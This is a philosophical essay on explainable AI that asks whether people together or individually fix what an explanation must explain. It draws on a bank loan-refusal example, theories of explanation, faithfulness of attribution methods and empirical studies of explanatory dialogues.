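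Mistaken questions are also easier to deal with. "Why did your colleague dislike my file?" falsely presupposes that a colleague disliked the file. The clerk can still respond properly by saying "Nobody read your file." Van Fraassen, following the logician Nuel Belnap, calls a reply that denies a question's presupposition a *corrective answer*.

Van Fraassen relies on "the context" to supply a single body of background knowledge, a single contrast class and a single relevance relation, but the applicant and the clerk have different background beliefs. The applicant's imply that a colleague disliked the file, and the clerk's imply that nobody read it, so the question arises against one background and not the other. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen allows that a contextual factor may be a tacit agreement between speaker and audience, which the social view emphasizes,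 or a commitment that one of them makes alone, which the individual view emphasizes. His theory identifies what must be settled before a question is definite, but either view could still be right about who settles it.

### Whether anything can explain anything

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the more serious objection that van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation. For example, if the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other dates that year, and the relevance relation is "astral influence", then a true description of the positions of the planets is a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that, on this theory, "almost anything can explain almost anything". Lloyd and Anderson (1993) set out this objection in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* before replying to it.

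The bank's model takes in dates of birth, so the clerk and the applicant could use the same trick. If they agree that star signs are the relevant sort of reason, "because you are a Scorpio" becomes a relevant answer to the applicant's question. This would be an extreme version of the social view, on which two people can make a reason relevant just by agreeing on it.

Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does restrict relevance. Accepted science determines which factors could matter, and the context then selects among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context in the theory. But Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated that van Fraassen might add restrictions. They argued that he would then have to admit that theories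 can have an objective merit besides fitting what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that the only way to tell which relations are objective is to consult the best available theories. They accept that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question.

The reply seems to answer the charge that the theory lets anything count as an explanation, but it limits what a conversation can settle. The applicant and the clerk can choose whether to discuss the cousin or last year, but they can't make star signs relevant by agreeing that they are. A supporter of the social view could point out that a scientific community sets this limit, but that community is much larger than two people at a counter, and it set the limit before they met.

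### Keeping the target fixed and varying the rest

Some software engineers avoid the problem by keeping the explanandum fixed and making the explanation relative to people and purposes. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), for example, defines something as an explanation of an explanandum X for a target group G if processing it in a context C makes any representative R of G understand X "with respect to aspect Y".

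*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) combines this definition with later ones and defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to R's understanding of X, in a context C, with a goal θ. A stricter version adds that the information must be provably correct and the contribution measurable. In the paper, a person's need for an explanation is separate from X and arises because that person doesn't understand X.

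X can be the refusal for both the applicant and the clerk. The applicant wants to get a loan in the spring, and "wait until you have been at your address for two years" contributes to understanding the refusal for that purpose. The clerk wants to check the data entry, and the printed list is more useful for that. On this account, the differences that the individual view emphasizes are real, but they are differences between people and goals, not in X.

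The definition also separates the context of the explanandum from the context of the explanation. In the paper's example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, he learns from an app that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. Likewise, the bank's computer refused the loan before the conversation at the counter. The claim that people settle things only as they talk can therefore hold for the goal but not for X. An explanation can even come before its explanandum, as when the clerk explains what the model will do with a future application.

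Part of the dispute returns when we apply this solution. The definition by Köhl and colleagues has a separate variable, Y, for the aspect, so when the applicant moves from the effect of the address to the bank's reasons for counting it, Y can change while X stays the same. *In Terms of Explainability* drops Y and lets the explanandum be either a whole system or an aspect of one. If each aspect is its own X, the applicant's change of subject changes X, so X is again not fixed.

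Specifying a target group is also a problem. The two applicants who want to know what to change before the spring belong to the same group and have the same goal. But one thinks the refusal came from a table of points and the other thinks it came from a member of staff who dislikes people, so the advice to wait helps only the first. A designer could put them in different groups, but would have to keep dividing groups whenever two members pictured the refusal differently, and might end up with one person in each.

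The definition also doesn't specify who sets the goal. The paper's examples of goals for the coffee machine include customer satisfaction and economic optimization, which may matter more to a manufacturer than to Bob. A bank that wants calm customers and an applicant who wants to challenge the bank's decision would judge the same information by different standards.

### Making common ground out of separate minds

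Conversation theorists can describe what the applicant and the clerk share without supposing that they share a mind. They call it *common ground*, a term that the philosopher Paul Grice introduced to the study of language use in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Common ground could supply the single background that van Fraassen's theory needs.

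Stalnaker, in *Common Ground* (2002), begins with one speaker. A speaker presupposes whatever they treat as background that everyone in the conversation shares, even if they are only pretending to believe it. The full definition, which *What is common ground?* quotes, builds up in levels. Let *p* be the statement that the applicant's recent move lowered the score. Then *p* is common ground between the applicant and the clerk if:

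1. both accept *p*;
2. both believe that both accept *p*;
3. both believe that both believe that both accept *p*;

and so on without end. The higher levels matter because two people can know the same thing without being able to rely on it. If both know about the move but each thinks the other blames income, the applicant can't simply ask, "Why does that count?" and expect the clerk to know what "that" means. The word "accept" matters too, since people can accept something for the sake of the conversation without believing it.

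*What is common ground?* calls the endless series of levels a fatal flaw, because both speaker and hearer would have to do infinite processing. That seems too harsh, since the definition requires people to have certain beliefs, not to work through them one at a time, and most people believe that 1,000,007 is greater than 6 without having thought about it. Defining common ground by a statement that refers to itself also avoids the series: both people have the information that *p*, and that they both have this very information.

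### Twelve paper figures

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, the psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people arrive at a shared way of talking about something. They seated eight pairs of Stanford students with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, received the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. The partners could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did the task six times, with a new order each time.

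In the first round, directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they averaged eight words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". In the simplest exchange, the director names the figure and the matcher says something like "okay". Directors and matchers placed only 18% of the figures this way in the first round, but 84% in the last.

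The matchers helped create these names. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director used that description in the next round. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier research in which people shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder than when talking to a listener. This comparison is better evidence for the social view than a recording of two people talking, because it suggests that a listener's responses have an effect that repetition alone does not.

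But the pairs constructed a way of identifying the figures, not the figures themselves, which were pieces of black paper stuck to cards before the students arrived. When the experimenters checked whether the cards matched, about 2% of the placements were wrong, even though both students had been satisfied with the order. A pair's acceptance could therefore settle that a figure was called "the ice skater", but not whether they had chosen the right card. The clerk and the applicant can likewise agree to call something "the address problem" without settling whether the address was the problem.

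The students also didn't need to see a figure in the same way. When one pair failed to agree on what a figure looked like, they called it "your monk and my machine-gun". They knew that their representations differed, and they used the difference to pick out the figure. This counts against the view that two people can share a target only if their representations of it match.

### Whether this reduces the social to the individual

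Everything in Stalnaker's definition is an attitude of either the applicant or the clerk, so the individual view may seem correct. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) likewise write of one person's beliefs about common ground, which need to be coordinated with the other's. If the applicant thinks it is common ground that a colleague disliked the file, that belief about common ground is false.

The same example shows the limits of the reduction. The applicant can't make something common ground by believing that it is, because it also depends on the clerk. Common ground consists of individual attitudes without belonging to either person, just as being the same height depends on each person's height but is a relation between the two. This doesn't fit the individual view, on which the explanandum is each person's own representation, because common ground requires both people to have attitudes to the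 same *p*.

Some theorists reject even this much reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view on which common ground is a structure of normative states rather than psychological ones. One way to understand these normative states is as commitments. Once the clerk has said that the address counted, the applicant can hold the clerk to that claim, and the clerk has to stand by it or take it back, even if the clerk no longer believes it.

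One weakness of common ground as an account of explaining is that people can settle for very little of it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that participants aim only for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". Listeners sometimes pretend to understand, because objecting may offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent. Status matters too. In Ragan's study of job interviews, cited by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, interviewers often interrupted the main business to clarify something, while candidates never did. Someone applying for a bank loan may be just as reluctant to interrupt. The common ground would then contain what the clerk found worth saying, but it might never include the applicant's real question.

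### Explaining without a shared target

The sociologist Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, thinks that communication doesn't require people to share thoughts. It may be surprising that this account keeps understanding so private, since Esposito was one of the twenty researchers behind *Explanation as a Social Practice*. The account comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that each person constructs their own thoughts, prompted by what the other says, without needing access to the other's mind. Language and other social structures usually keep these thoughts coordinated. Luhmann rejected the older view that a message carries a thought, or part of one, from one person to another.

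When coordination fails, someone asks for an explanation. Luhmann describes the reply as a reformulation "with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that the other person can more easily continue from it. If the applicant doesn't understand "insufficient residential stability", the clerk can say, "You moved four months ago." The applicant understands this in their own way, perhaps as a reproach, and replies that they had to look after a parent. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the partner understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate", as the applicant does here.

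This account avoids the contradiction between the social and individual views by dropping the claim that both people must address the same thing. They can have separate thoughts about the refusal as long as the conversation continues in a controlled way. The account also applies easily to machines. People explain their actions afterward without revealing what their neurons did, and Esposito thinks it is a double standard to demand more of an algorithm. A second program can explain the credit model's output by a process quite different from the model's own. Esposito connects this with European data protection law, which requires that people be able to contest automated decisions but doesn't require companies to disclose the whole algorithm.

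The test for success seems too easy to pass. Suppose the bank's chatbot says, wrongly, that the applicant's income was the reason for the refusal. The applicant understands, objects, and sends in payslips that show a higher income. The explanation passes because the applicant has responded, objected and elaborated, but the bank would still refuse the loan even without the income deduction. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use an algorithm's results well. In this case, though, the applicant used the explanation sensibly, and the problem is that it was false.

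Esposito could answer that the purpose of explaining is control, and the applicant never gained any control over the decision. That is a better standard, but it requires the explanation to fit what the model does. Esposito also says that explanations help people understand "what we have done and why". The applicant and the clerk may understand the refusal from separate perspectives, but if the bank did something, they are both trying to understand the same thing.

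### Two perspectives on one process

Researchers in education faced a similar dispute earlier. In *Where Is the Mind?* (1994), Paul Cobb, a mathematics education researcher, discussed whether learning happens in a child's head or in the child's participation in social practices. He proposed treating individual and social constructivism as complementary. The individual perspective is useful for studying what a pupil learns and how, and the social perspective for studying the conditions that make the learning possible. Researchers who use one perspective take for granted something that those who use the other examine. Cobb argued that researchers should choose between them according to the problem they are trying to solve.

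This works well as advice for XAI. A bank that wants to know why applicants never ask about addresses should study the roles and routines at its counter. If it wants to know why one applicant took an accurate list as proof of prejudice, it should find out how that applicant understands the decision. Few researchers would give up either kind of study.

Cobb's proposal can still seem to evade the original question, though. Two perspectives can complement each other, as a road map and a soil map of the same valley do, but only if their claims are compatible. If two people address the same explanandum according to one theory, and each can address only their own according to another, calling the theories perspectives doesn't remove the contradiction. One of the claims has to change, as happened in the ontological reconstruction, which allowed people to address a shared question *through* their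 own representations.

Cobb could reply that there is no fact about where the mind is, apart from what each description helps us to do. That may be defensible for minds, but it is harder to accept when the clerk and the applicant have wrongly agreed to blame income. Someone would have to look at the credit model to find the mistake, because studying how they reached the agreement or what each of them now believes wouldn't reveal it.

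## How far the AI system itself fixes what must be explained

The credit model can show that the clerk and the applicant were wrong to blame income, whatever the two of them believe. Perhaps, then, the explanandum was in the model all along, and both the social and the individual view look for it in the wrong place. Many XAI researchers work as if this were so, though they rarely say it outright. *Emergent, not Immanent* attributes three assumptions to them:

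- The explanandum exists inside the model.
- People can discover at least some explananda.
- The tools and the people who use them have almost no effect on the explanandum.

On this realist view, explaining a refusal is like finding a fault in an engine. A mechanic may look in the wrong place, but that doesn't change the fault.

### What a network might contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a strong form of realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal workings. A network that does well on cases it has never seen must have learned regularities from its training data, and these regularities give it internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for an ideal account of how that structure turns inputs into outputs, and they think researchers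 can extract it.

An explanation can be faithful to a network in two ways. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose two credit models give every application the same score. One deducts points for a recent move, while the other finds similar past borrowers and averages their records. "It deducts points for a recent move" predicts the scores of both models but describes the steps of only one. The applicant has no reason to care about this difference, but an engineer who wants to replace the old records has one. So "what the model did" can refer to at least two things, the scores it gave and the steps that produced them, and both are facts about the model.

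Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect to find something in a network that is closer to an explanans than to an explanandum. Their aim of explaining how networks generalize did not come from the weights. They accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. Someone who needs a safety guarantee, for example, needs more precision than someone who wants to make crude adjustments.

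### A convincing letter

The best argument for realism is that if people decide what must be explained, an explanation can satisfy them and still be false about the system. In XAI terms, it would lack *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the AI system did.

Suppose the bank has a language model write its refusal letters using the application form but not the credit model. The letter says the bank refused the loan because self-employment makes the applicant's income unstable. The applicant already suspected this and is convinced, and the clerk finds the explanation sensible. But the credit model doesn't take employment as an input. The applicant gives up the business for a salaried job at the same pay, reapplies a month later, and scores 0.46 again.

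*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists a similar case among bad explanations, one that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. The letter fits the applicant's mental model very well, so a good fit can't be enough to make an explanation good. In general, feeling convinced by an explanation is poor evidence that it is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent studies in which people often found a language model's explanations of its own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

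Supporters of the social view can accept this argument by saying that people decide which question an explanation must answer, while the model determines the answer. The argument is a bigger problem for the individual view, which already makes it hard to explain how a person's picture of the refusal could be mistaken.

The usual explanations of an AI model come from a second, simpler model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can show these explanations are faithful to the original. If people could see that the simpler model worked just as the original does, they would already understand the original and wouldn't need the explanation. So the explanation is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. This is a good argument against treating the simpler model as a substitute for the whole original, but it doesn't apply to every individual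 claim about the original. The clerk can check that the address lowered the score by changing the address and running the model again, without knowing how the model works internally.

### Checking an answer requires a question

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that one can check faithfulness only against a definite claim, and that common forms of explanation don't make one. For example, a list of important inputs might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Researchers test the first reading by deleting the listed inputs and the second by keeping only them. The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

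*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Applicants are disqualified if they have net assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home, and this family is disqualified on both grounds. A language model explains the refusal by saying that the family's assets are over the limit, which is true and enough for a refusal. But the refusal doesn't depend on the assets, because if the family brings them under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

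Arunkumar had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules. When a refusal had several independent reasons, checking whether the explanation gave correct ones was almost useless for telling whether acting on it could help. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason, no change to the things cited would have reversed the refusal.

American lending law leaves a similar choice open. A lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The letter about self-employment would break this rule. But as Shanklin and colleagues explain, the official interpretation allows more than one method for selecting the reasons. Lenders can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and these comparisons can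 identify different factors.

Shanklin and colleagues also examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. It divides the difference between a refused applicant's score and an approved applicant's among the factors responsible. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together, so the procedure assigns 2 points to each.

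| Factor | Points the procedure assigns | Points removed by fixing this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, though fixing either of the other factors would help more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Both columns are correct, but one shows how much each factor contributed and the other shows how much fixing it would help.

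Ranking factors by the right-hand column wouldn't always work either. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the housing case, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both would be ranked as having no effect.

### Two methods and the questions they build in

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* sorts XAI methods by their assumptions about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. It finds that small technical changes to a method can greatly change these assumptions. Two of its examples, Gradients and Integrated Gradients, give different results for the applicant's address.

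Suppose the deduction for a recent move stays at 0.06 for the first year, then shrinks steadily to zero at two years, and doesn't depend on the other inputs. The applicant has been at the address for four months.

*Gradients* measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. At four months the slope is zero, because a few more days would make no difference, so the method gives the address an importance of zero. According to the analysis, the developers of Gradients assume that the explanation exists and that calculus gives full access to it. Of the methods used as examples in the analysis, Gradients is therefore the closest to the realist view.

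*Integrated Gradients* compares the input with a reference that the user chooses. For a single input like this one, the calculation is:

contribution = (applicant's value − reference value) × average slope between them

If the reference is 24 months, the slope between four and 24 months is zero for eight months and 0.005 per month for the other 12, which averages 0.003. The contribution is (4 − 24) × 0.003 = −0.06. If the reference is ten months, the slope is zero throughout, so the contribution is also zero.

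According to the analysis, Integrated Gradients is "postmodern" because it can explain an input only relative to a reference point. That label seems too strong, because once someone has chosen two years as the reference, the model determines the answer, −0.06, whatever anyone thinks. The reference works much like a contrast class.

Gradients also have a built-in question, which is whether a tiny change would help. This question is easier to overlook because the user doesn't have to choose a reference. Zero is the correct slope for the address, but an applicant who took it to mean that the address didn't matter would be badly mistaken.

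People can also misread a statement about what would have changed the decision. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), an applicant with $4,000 in her account learns that she would need $14,000 to get a loan. She may conclude that people with similar finances would all get one if they saved about $10,000 more. With a complex model, that conclusion can be false even if the statement about her is true.

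### What XAI algorithms can answer

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, whose spam filter has caught an email. They list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter classed this email as spam, how it distinguishes spam from other mail, whether it works like her old filter, why its classification differs from hers, and what makes an email spam.

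They argue that XAI algorithms address only the question of how the filter tells spam from other mail. What makes an email spam is a question about the world. Why the filter classed this email as spam depends partly on how its developers trained it, and the algorithms typically examine a finished model without that information. Asking how the filter differs from another filter or from Alice's own judgment gets a trivial answer, because complex models hardly ever work alike. The remaining question is how to represent a model "as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes", meaning attributes people can understand and talk about, such as the sender's domain.

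Doing this is difficult for two reasons. First, a simpler function is usually a less accurate approximation of the model, and how much accuracy to give up depends on the user. Second, what the model computes has to be translated into terms the user understands. A filter might rely on a single computed number that tracks the word "money", in which case someone can discover the connection and tell Alice. But the number might track nothing that people have a word for. The realist could then be right that something in the model produced the result, though nobody could explain it to Alice in terms she understands.

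Which attributes count as interpreted also depends on the audience. A sender's IP address means something to a system administrator but perhaps nothing to Alice. So even this very technical account of what XAI algorithms do has to include the people they are for.

Renftle and colleagues seem too strict about Alice's question of why the filter caught this email, though they acknowledge that it has several readings. She may only want to know which words made the difference, and an algorithm can identify them by changing words and running the filter again. Their argument works better for the applicant's last question at the bank, about why moving house is a bad sign, because an algorithm that examines only the finished credit model can't recover the bank's reasons for using it.

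### Does the explanandum emerge?

*Emergent, not Immanent* rejects realism much more thoroughly. It draws on Barad, who built on the work of the physicist Niels Bohr. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as particles in others, and Bohr held that what physicists observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad concluded more generally that things have no definite boundaries or properties apart from the arrangements in which people investigate them.

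On the Baradian reading of XAI, the explanandum, the explainer and the tool are formed together during interpretation. They also depend on the model and the setting, so changing the explainer, tool, model or setting can change what there is to explain. At the bank, "the effect of the address" would appear with Integrated Gradients and a two-year reference but not with Gradients, and there would be no further fact about whether the address really mattered.

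In support, *Emergent, not Immanent* cites a finding by Meloux and colleagues that a single method can generate several incompatible explanations. It also discusses a study that grouped some of a language model's internal features under the label "Michael Jordan", though some of them responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners.

This is good evidence that tools and people make a difference, but it doesn't show that there was nothing in the model beforehand. The label is misleading because the features respond to air conditioners, whatever anyone calls them. The paper also objects that simplified versions of a model don't preserve "the model's actual logic", an objection that is hard to make sense of if the model has no logic until someone interprets it. And it holds that explanations gain credibility when different methods repeatedly converge, which is easiest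 to understand if there is something for them to converge on.

The paper describes its framework as primarily conceptual and doesn't test it in a full empirical study. Engineers could test it by building a credit model with a hidden quirk, such as a penalty for one street. Several teams with different tools and backgrounds would study the model independently and predict its scores for new applications. If most teams found the street and predicted the scores correctly, that would count against the Baradian reading. If teams answering the same question gave incompatible accounts, and each could predict only the results it got with its own tools, that would support that reading.

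A defender of this reading could reply that the teams share a scientific culture, or that planting the quirk was part of the arrangement. But if the reading fits every possible result, it makes no prediction about AI systems. It would then be more useful as advice to report which tool, person and setting produced an explanation.

### True answers and worthwhile questions

The system's behavior rules out some targets of explanation but leaves many legitimate ones. The bank's model doesn't penalize self-employment, so nobody can explain why it does. But as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes, a model can give income half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular case, and someone could want either fact explained.

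In a more troubling example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had an income above $3,000, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, and the bank could confirm each by running the model again. The model's output depended on gender before anyone asked about it. But the model doesn't determine which statement the bank should have given her. That depends on what she needs to know and on what the law forbids lenders to do.

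## What studies of explanatory conversations show

If people settle the explanandum together, we would expect it to change in response to what the explainee says, and it may end up as something neither person would have chosen alone. If each person works from a mental representation, we would expect explainers to rely on their own representation, adjusted by their model of the explainee.

These expectations overlap because an explainee's question can change the explainer's partner model. A change of subject straight after a question therefore fits both views, and most of the changes researchers have recorded are of this kind.

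### Doctors and parents

Researchers recorded eleven consultations at a children's surgery clinic in Bielefeld, in which eight doctors explained planned operations to parents and children. They divided the talk into monological phases, where one person spoke and the others at most said "mhm", and dialogical phases, where people took turns. Monological phases made up 73.5% of the talk. The two kinds of phase alternated throughout, whereas designers of explainable AI have tended to assume that an explanation is a lecture followed by questions.

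Doctors started most of the monological phases, and parents or children started most of the dialogical ones, although a doctor also started a dialogical phase in ten of the eleven consultations.

In one consultation, a doctor described how surgeons would straighten a boy's broken bone and fix it with wires. A parent asked whether a colleague had already tried to set it. The doctor said yes and explained why the first attempt had not been enough. The parent's question had given the doctor something new to explain, as one would expect on the social view.

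But the researchers analyzed only the talk about the operation, which they treated from the start as the core explanandum. Their numbers therefore measure who took the initiative, not whether the explanandum changed during the conversation. All the recordings also came from one hospital, where parents had to consent to the operation at the end, which may have given the doctors a fixed list of points to cover.

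### Explaining a game from memory

Terfloth and colleagues looked more closely at what people explain and why, using the board game Quarto. A player wins by completing a row of four pieces that share a trait, such as height or color, but the opponent chooses which piece the player places. Twenty explainers taught the game to 20 people who didn't know it, taking seven and a half minutes on average. Coders then marked which remarks were about the game's Architecture (pieces, board, rules) and which were about its Relevance (strategy, difficulty, what makes it fun).

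They found 605 segments about Architecture and 273 about Relevance. Architecture dominated the first third of the explanations especially, and Relevance came in later.

Ten of the explainers watched a video of their own explanation and explained their choices of what to say. They gave 28 reasons for opening with Architecture, and 26 of these came from their own plans, such as wanting to describe the pieces before the goal. Two explainees had asked for something early on, but their explainers didn't mention those requests as reasons. The explainers gave 17 reasons for the later moves to Relevance, nine about the explainee's needs and eight about their own plans. One explainee couldn't see why anyone would hand an opponent a winning piece, so the explainer moved from the rule to the strategy behind it.

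The openings fit the individual view well. The later moves look more social, but the nine reasons concern needs as the explainer perceived them, which is what a partner model contains.

Schaffer and colleagues interviewed nine explainers about such needs before and after the explanation, and again while reviewing the video. Beforehand, the explainers made 107 remarks about the explainee's likely interest in the Relevance of board games and only 58 about Architecture. They expected someone who would care about winning, strategy and company, yet they began by explaining the pieces, which are part of the Architecture. They seem to have started with their own plan against their partner model, which fits poorly with a version of the individual view that expects the two to work together. The interview questions may have exaggerated the mismatch, though, because one asked what the explainee would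 enjoy about board games, and people are less likely to enjoy architectural details such as the number of squares.

During the explanation, the explainers' ideas about their partners came increasingly from the partners. The counts below come from the video interviews.

| Part of the explanation | Remarks about the explainee's interests | Of these, interests the explainee had expressed |
|---|---|---|
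| Start | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| Middle | 89 | 68 (76%) |
| End | 29 | 27 (93%) |

Explainers had particular trouble anticipating questions about Relevance, such as what the point of a rule was. Some said they had been too busy explaining to pay attention to what the other person needed.

This is the clearest sign in either study that explainees influence the direction of an explanation, but the percentages are probably too high. The researchers chose which scenes to replay, and their criteria included misunderstandings and changes of speaker, which favors moments when the explainee had just spoken. The counts also include repeated remarks by the same nine people. The two studies are not independent, because the same comment by the same explainer appears in both. Both analyses also rely on the explainers' accounts of what the explainees wanted.

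### Finding a gap alone

People can also discover on their own what they don't understand. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants learned a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

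Participants rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite an estimate from two of the original studies that the illusion was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

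Someone might rate their understanding of zippers at five, then start writing an explanation and get stuck at the slider. The gap they found was there before they noticed it, so Rohlfing and colleagues' claim that people identify such gaps through interaction doesn't seem to hold for every gap. The social view is still partly right here, because the experimenters rather than the participants chose the zipper and decided that understanding it meant knowing every step.

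It is less certain that the fall in ratings reflects a gap in people's knowledge of zippers in particular. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks this while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. If participants first rate how well they can use a zipper and later how well they know its mechanism, their ratings can fall because they are answering a different question. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the scale, which should have reduced this problem but perhaps did not remove it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an *unrelated* phenomenon also lowers people's ratings. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have only discovered a gap in their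 knowledge of one thing.

Social context may affect how much people overrate their own understanding. In earlier experiments by Gaviria and Corredor, this illusion was larger for topics that people thought it socially desirable to understand. But in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, which used events from national history, social desirability had no direct effect. Psychologists don't agree on what causes the illusion.

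*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. This illusion matters for any system that explains only when asked, because an applicant who has it would have no questions for the bank's chatbot.

### Eight groups and twelve individuals

If a group can share an explanandum, people who receive explanations together might want something different explained than people who receive them alone. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave the same material to 31 people in eight focus groups and to 12 individually. None had expertise in machine learning. The material described a system that the Austrian employment agency had commissioned to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The agency put the system on hold in 2021, before using it live.

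Participants could choose from 36 printed sheets, each with a question and answer, covering the system's data, internal details, use and political context. They then answered four questions about Harald, a fictional job seeker, including which of three bands the system would put him in.

On average, the individuals got about three of the four questions right and the group members about two. Several individuals worked out Harald's exact score, but no group did. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people working alone could concentrate better. Education may also have helped, since 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. However, one group made up mostly of graduates also failed to calculate the score.

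In the groups, a question could change as people discussed it. The first task asked whether Harald could change the data stored about him, for example to correct it. One group member went down the list of entries and observed that Harald could get married, have children or switch careers. Another asked what "change" meant. By then the discussion had moved beyond whether Harald could have a mistake corrected. The group had come up with its own question, as the social view predicts, but the agency's rules still determined the answer to the question on the sheet.

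Not everyone contributed equally. Groups of job counselors and trainers who knew each other divided the reading and filled gaps in each other's knowledge. Members of the two groups that included job seekers gave up more often. One said they were too stupid for the task, and another said that everything had already been said. The people such a system would score were therefore the most likely to stop helping decide what needed explaining.

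Participants also rated their understanding before and after. The rating rose for 12 people, fell for 11 and stayed the same for 20, although many said they had learned something. One said their understanding was still "good", but much better informed than the first time. As in the experiments on explanatory depth, people seem to judge their understanding against what they now realize there is to know.

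Schmude and colleagues had to print all the answers in advance, so no explainer could respond to anyone. Their comparison provides evidence about explainees helping each other, but not about whether an explainer and an explainee decide together what the explanation must explain.

### Language models as explainers

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had people chat with a language model for up to 15 minutes about Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep. The model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. In one condition, the researchers told the model only to act as an explainer. In the other, they also told it to monitor and scaffold, and defined both terms. The analysis covered 277 participants.

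| Average result | Basic instructions | Co-constructive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| How co-constructive the model seemed (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The co-constructive model asked more questions and tested what people already knew, and participants contributed more. But neither difference in understanding was statistically significant. With the co-constructive model, more participants did very well on the comprehension test, and more did badly. Participants who explained things back to it tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak.

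The model didn't scaffold consistently either. In the 14 chats where a participant signaled confusion, a measure of reading difficulty fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto.

A supporter of the social view could object that the test only measured learning about an assigned topic. Fichtel and colleagues say that both parties adapt the explanandum during a dialogue, but they assigned each participant a topic partly to limit this, and tested everyone on that topic with the same questions. They also told the co-constructive model not to suggest any topics. Suppose a participant starts with how black holes form and becomes curious about what would happen to someone who fell in. The participant and the model may work out a very good explanation of that, but the participant would get no credit for it on the test. So the result counts against the claim that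 these instructions help people learn an assigned topic, but leaves open whether participants and the model settled on a target together. It is also weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

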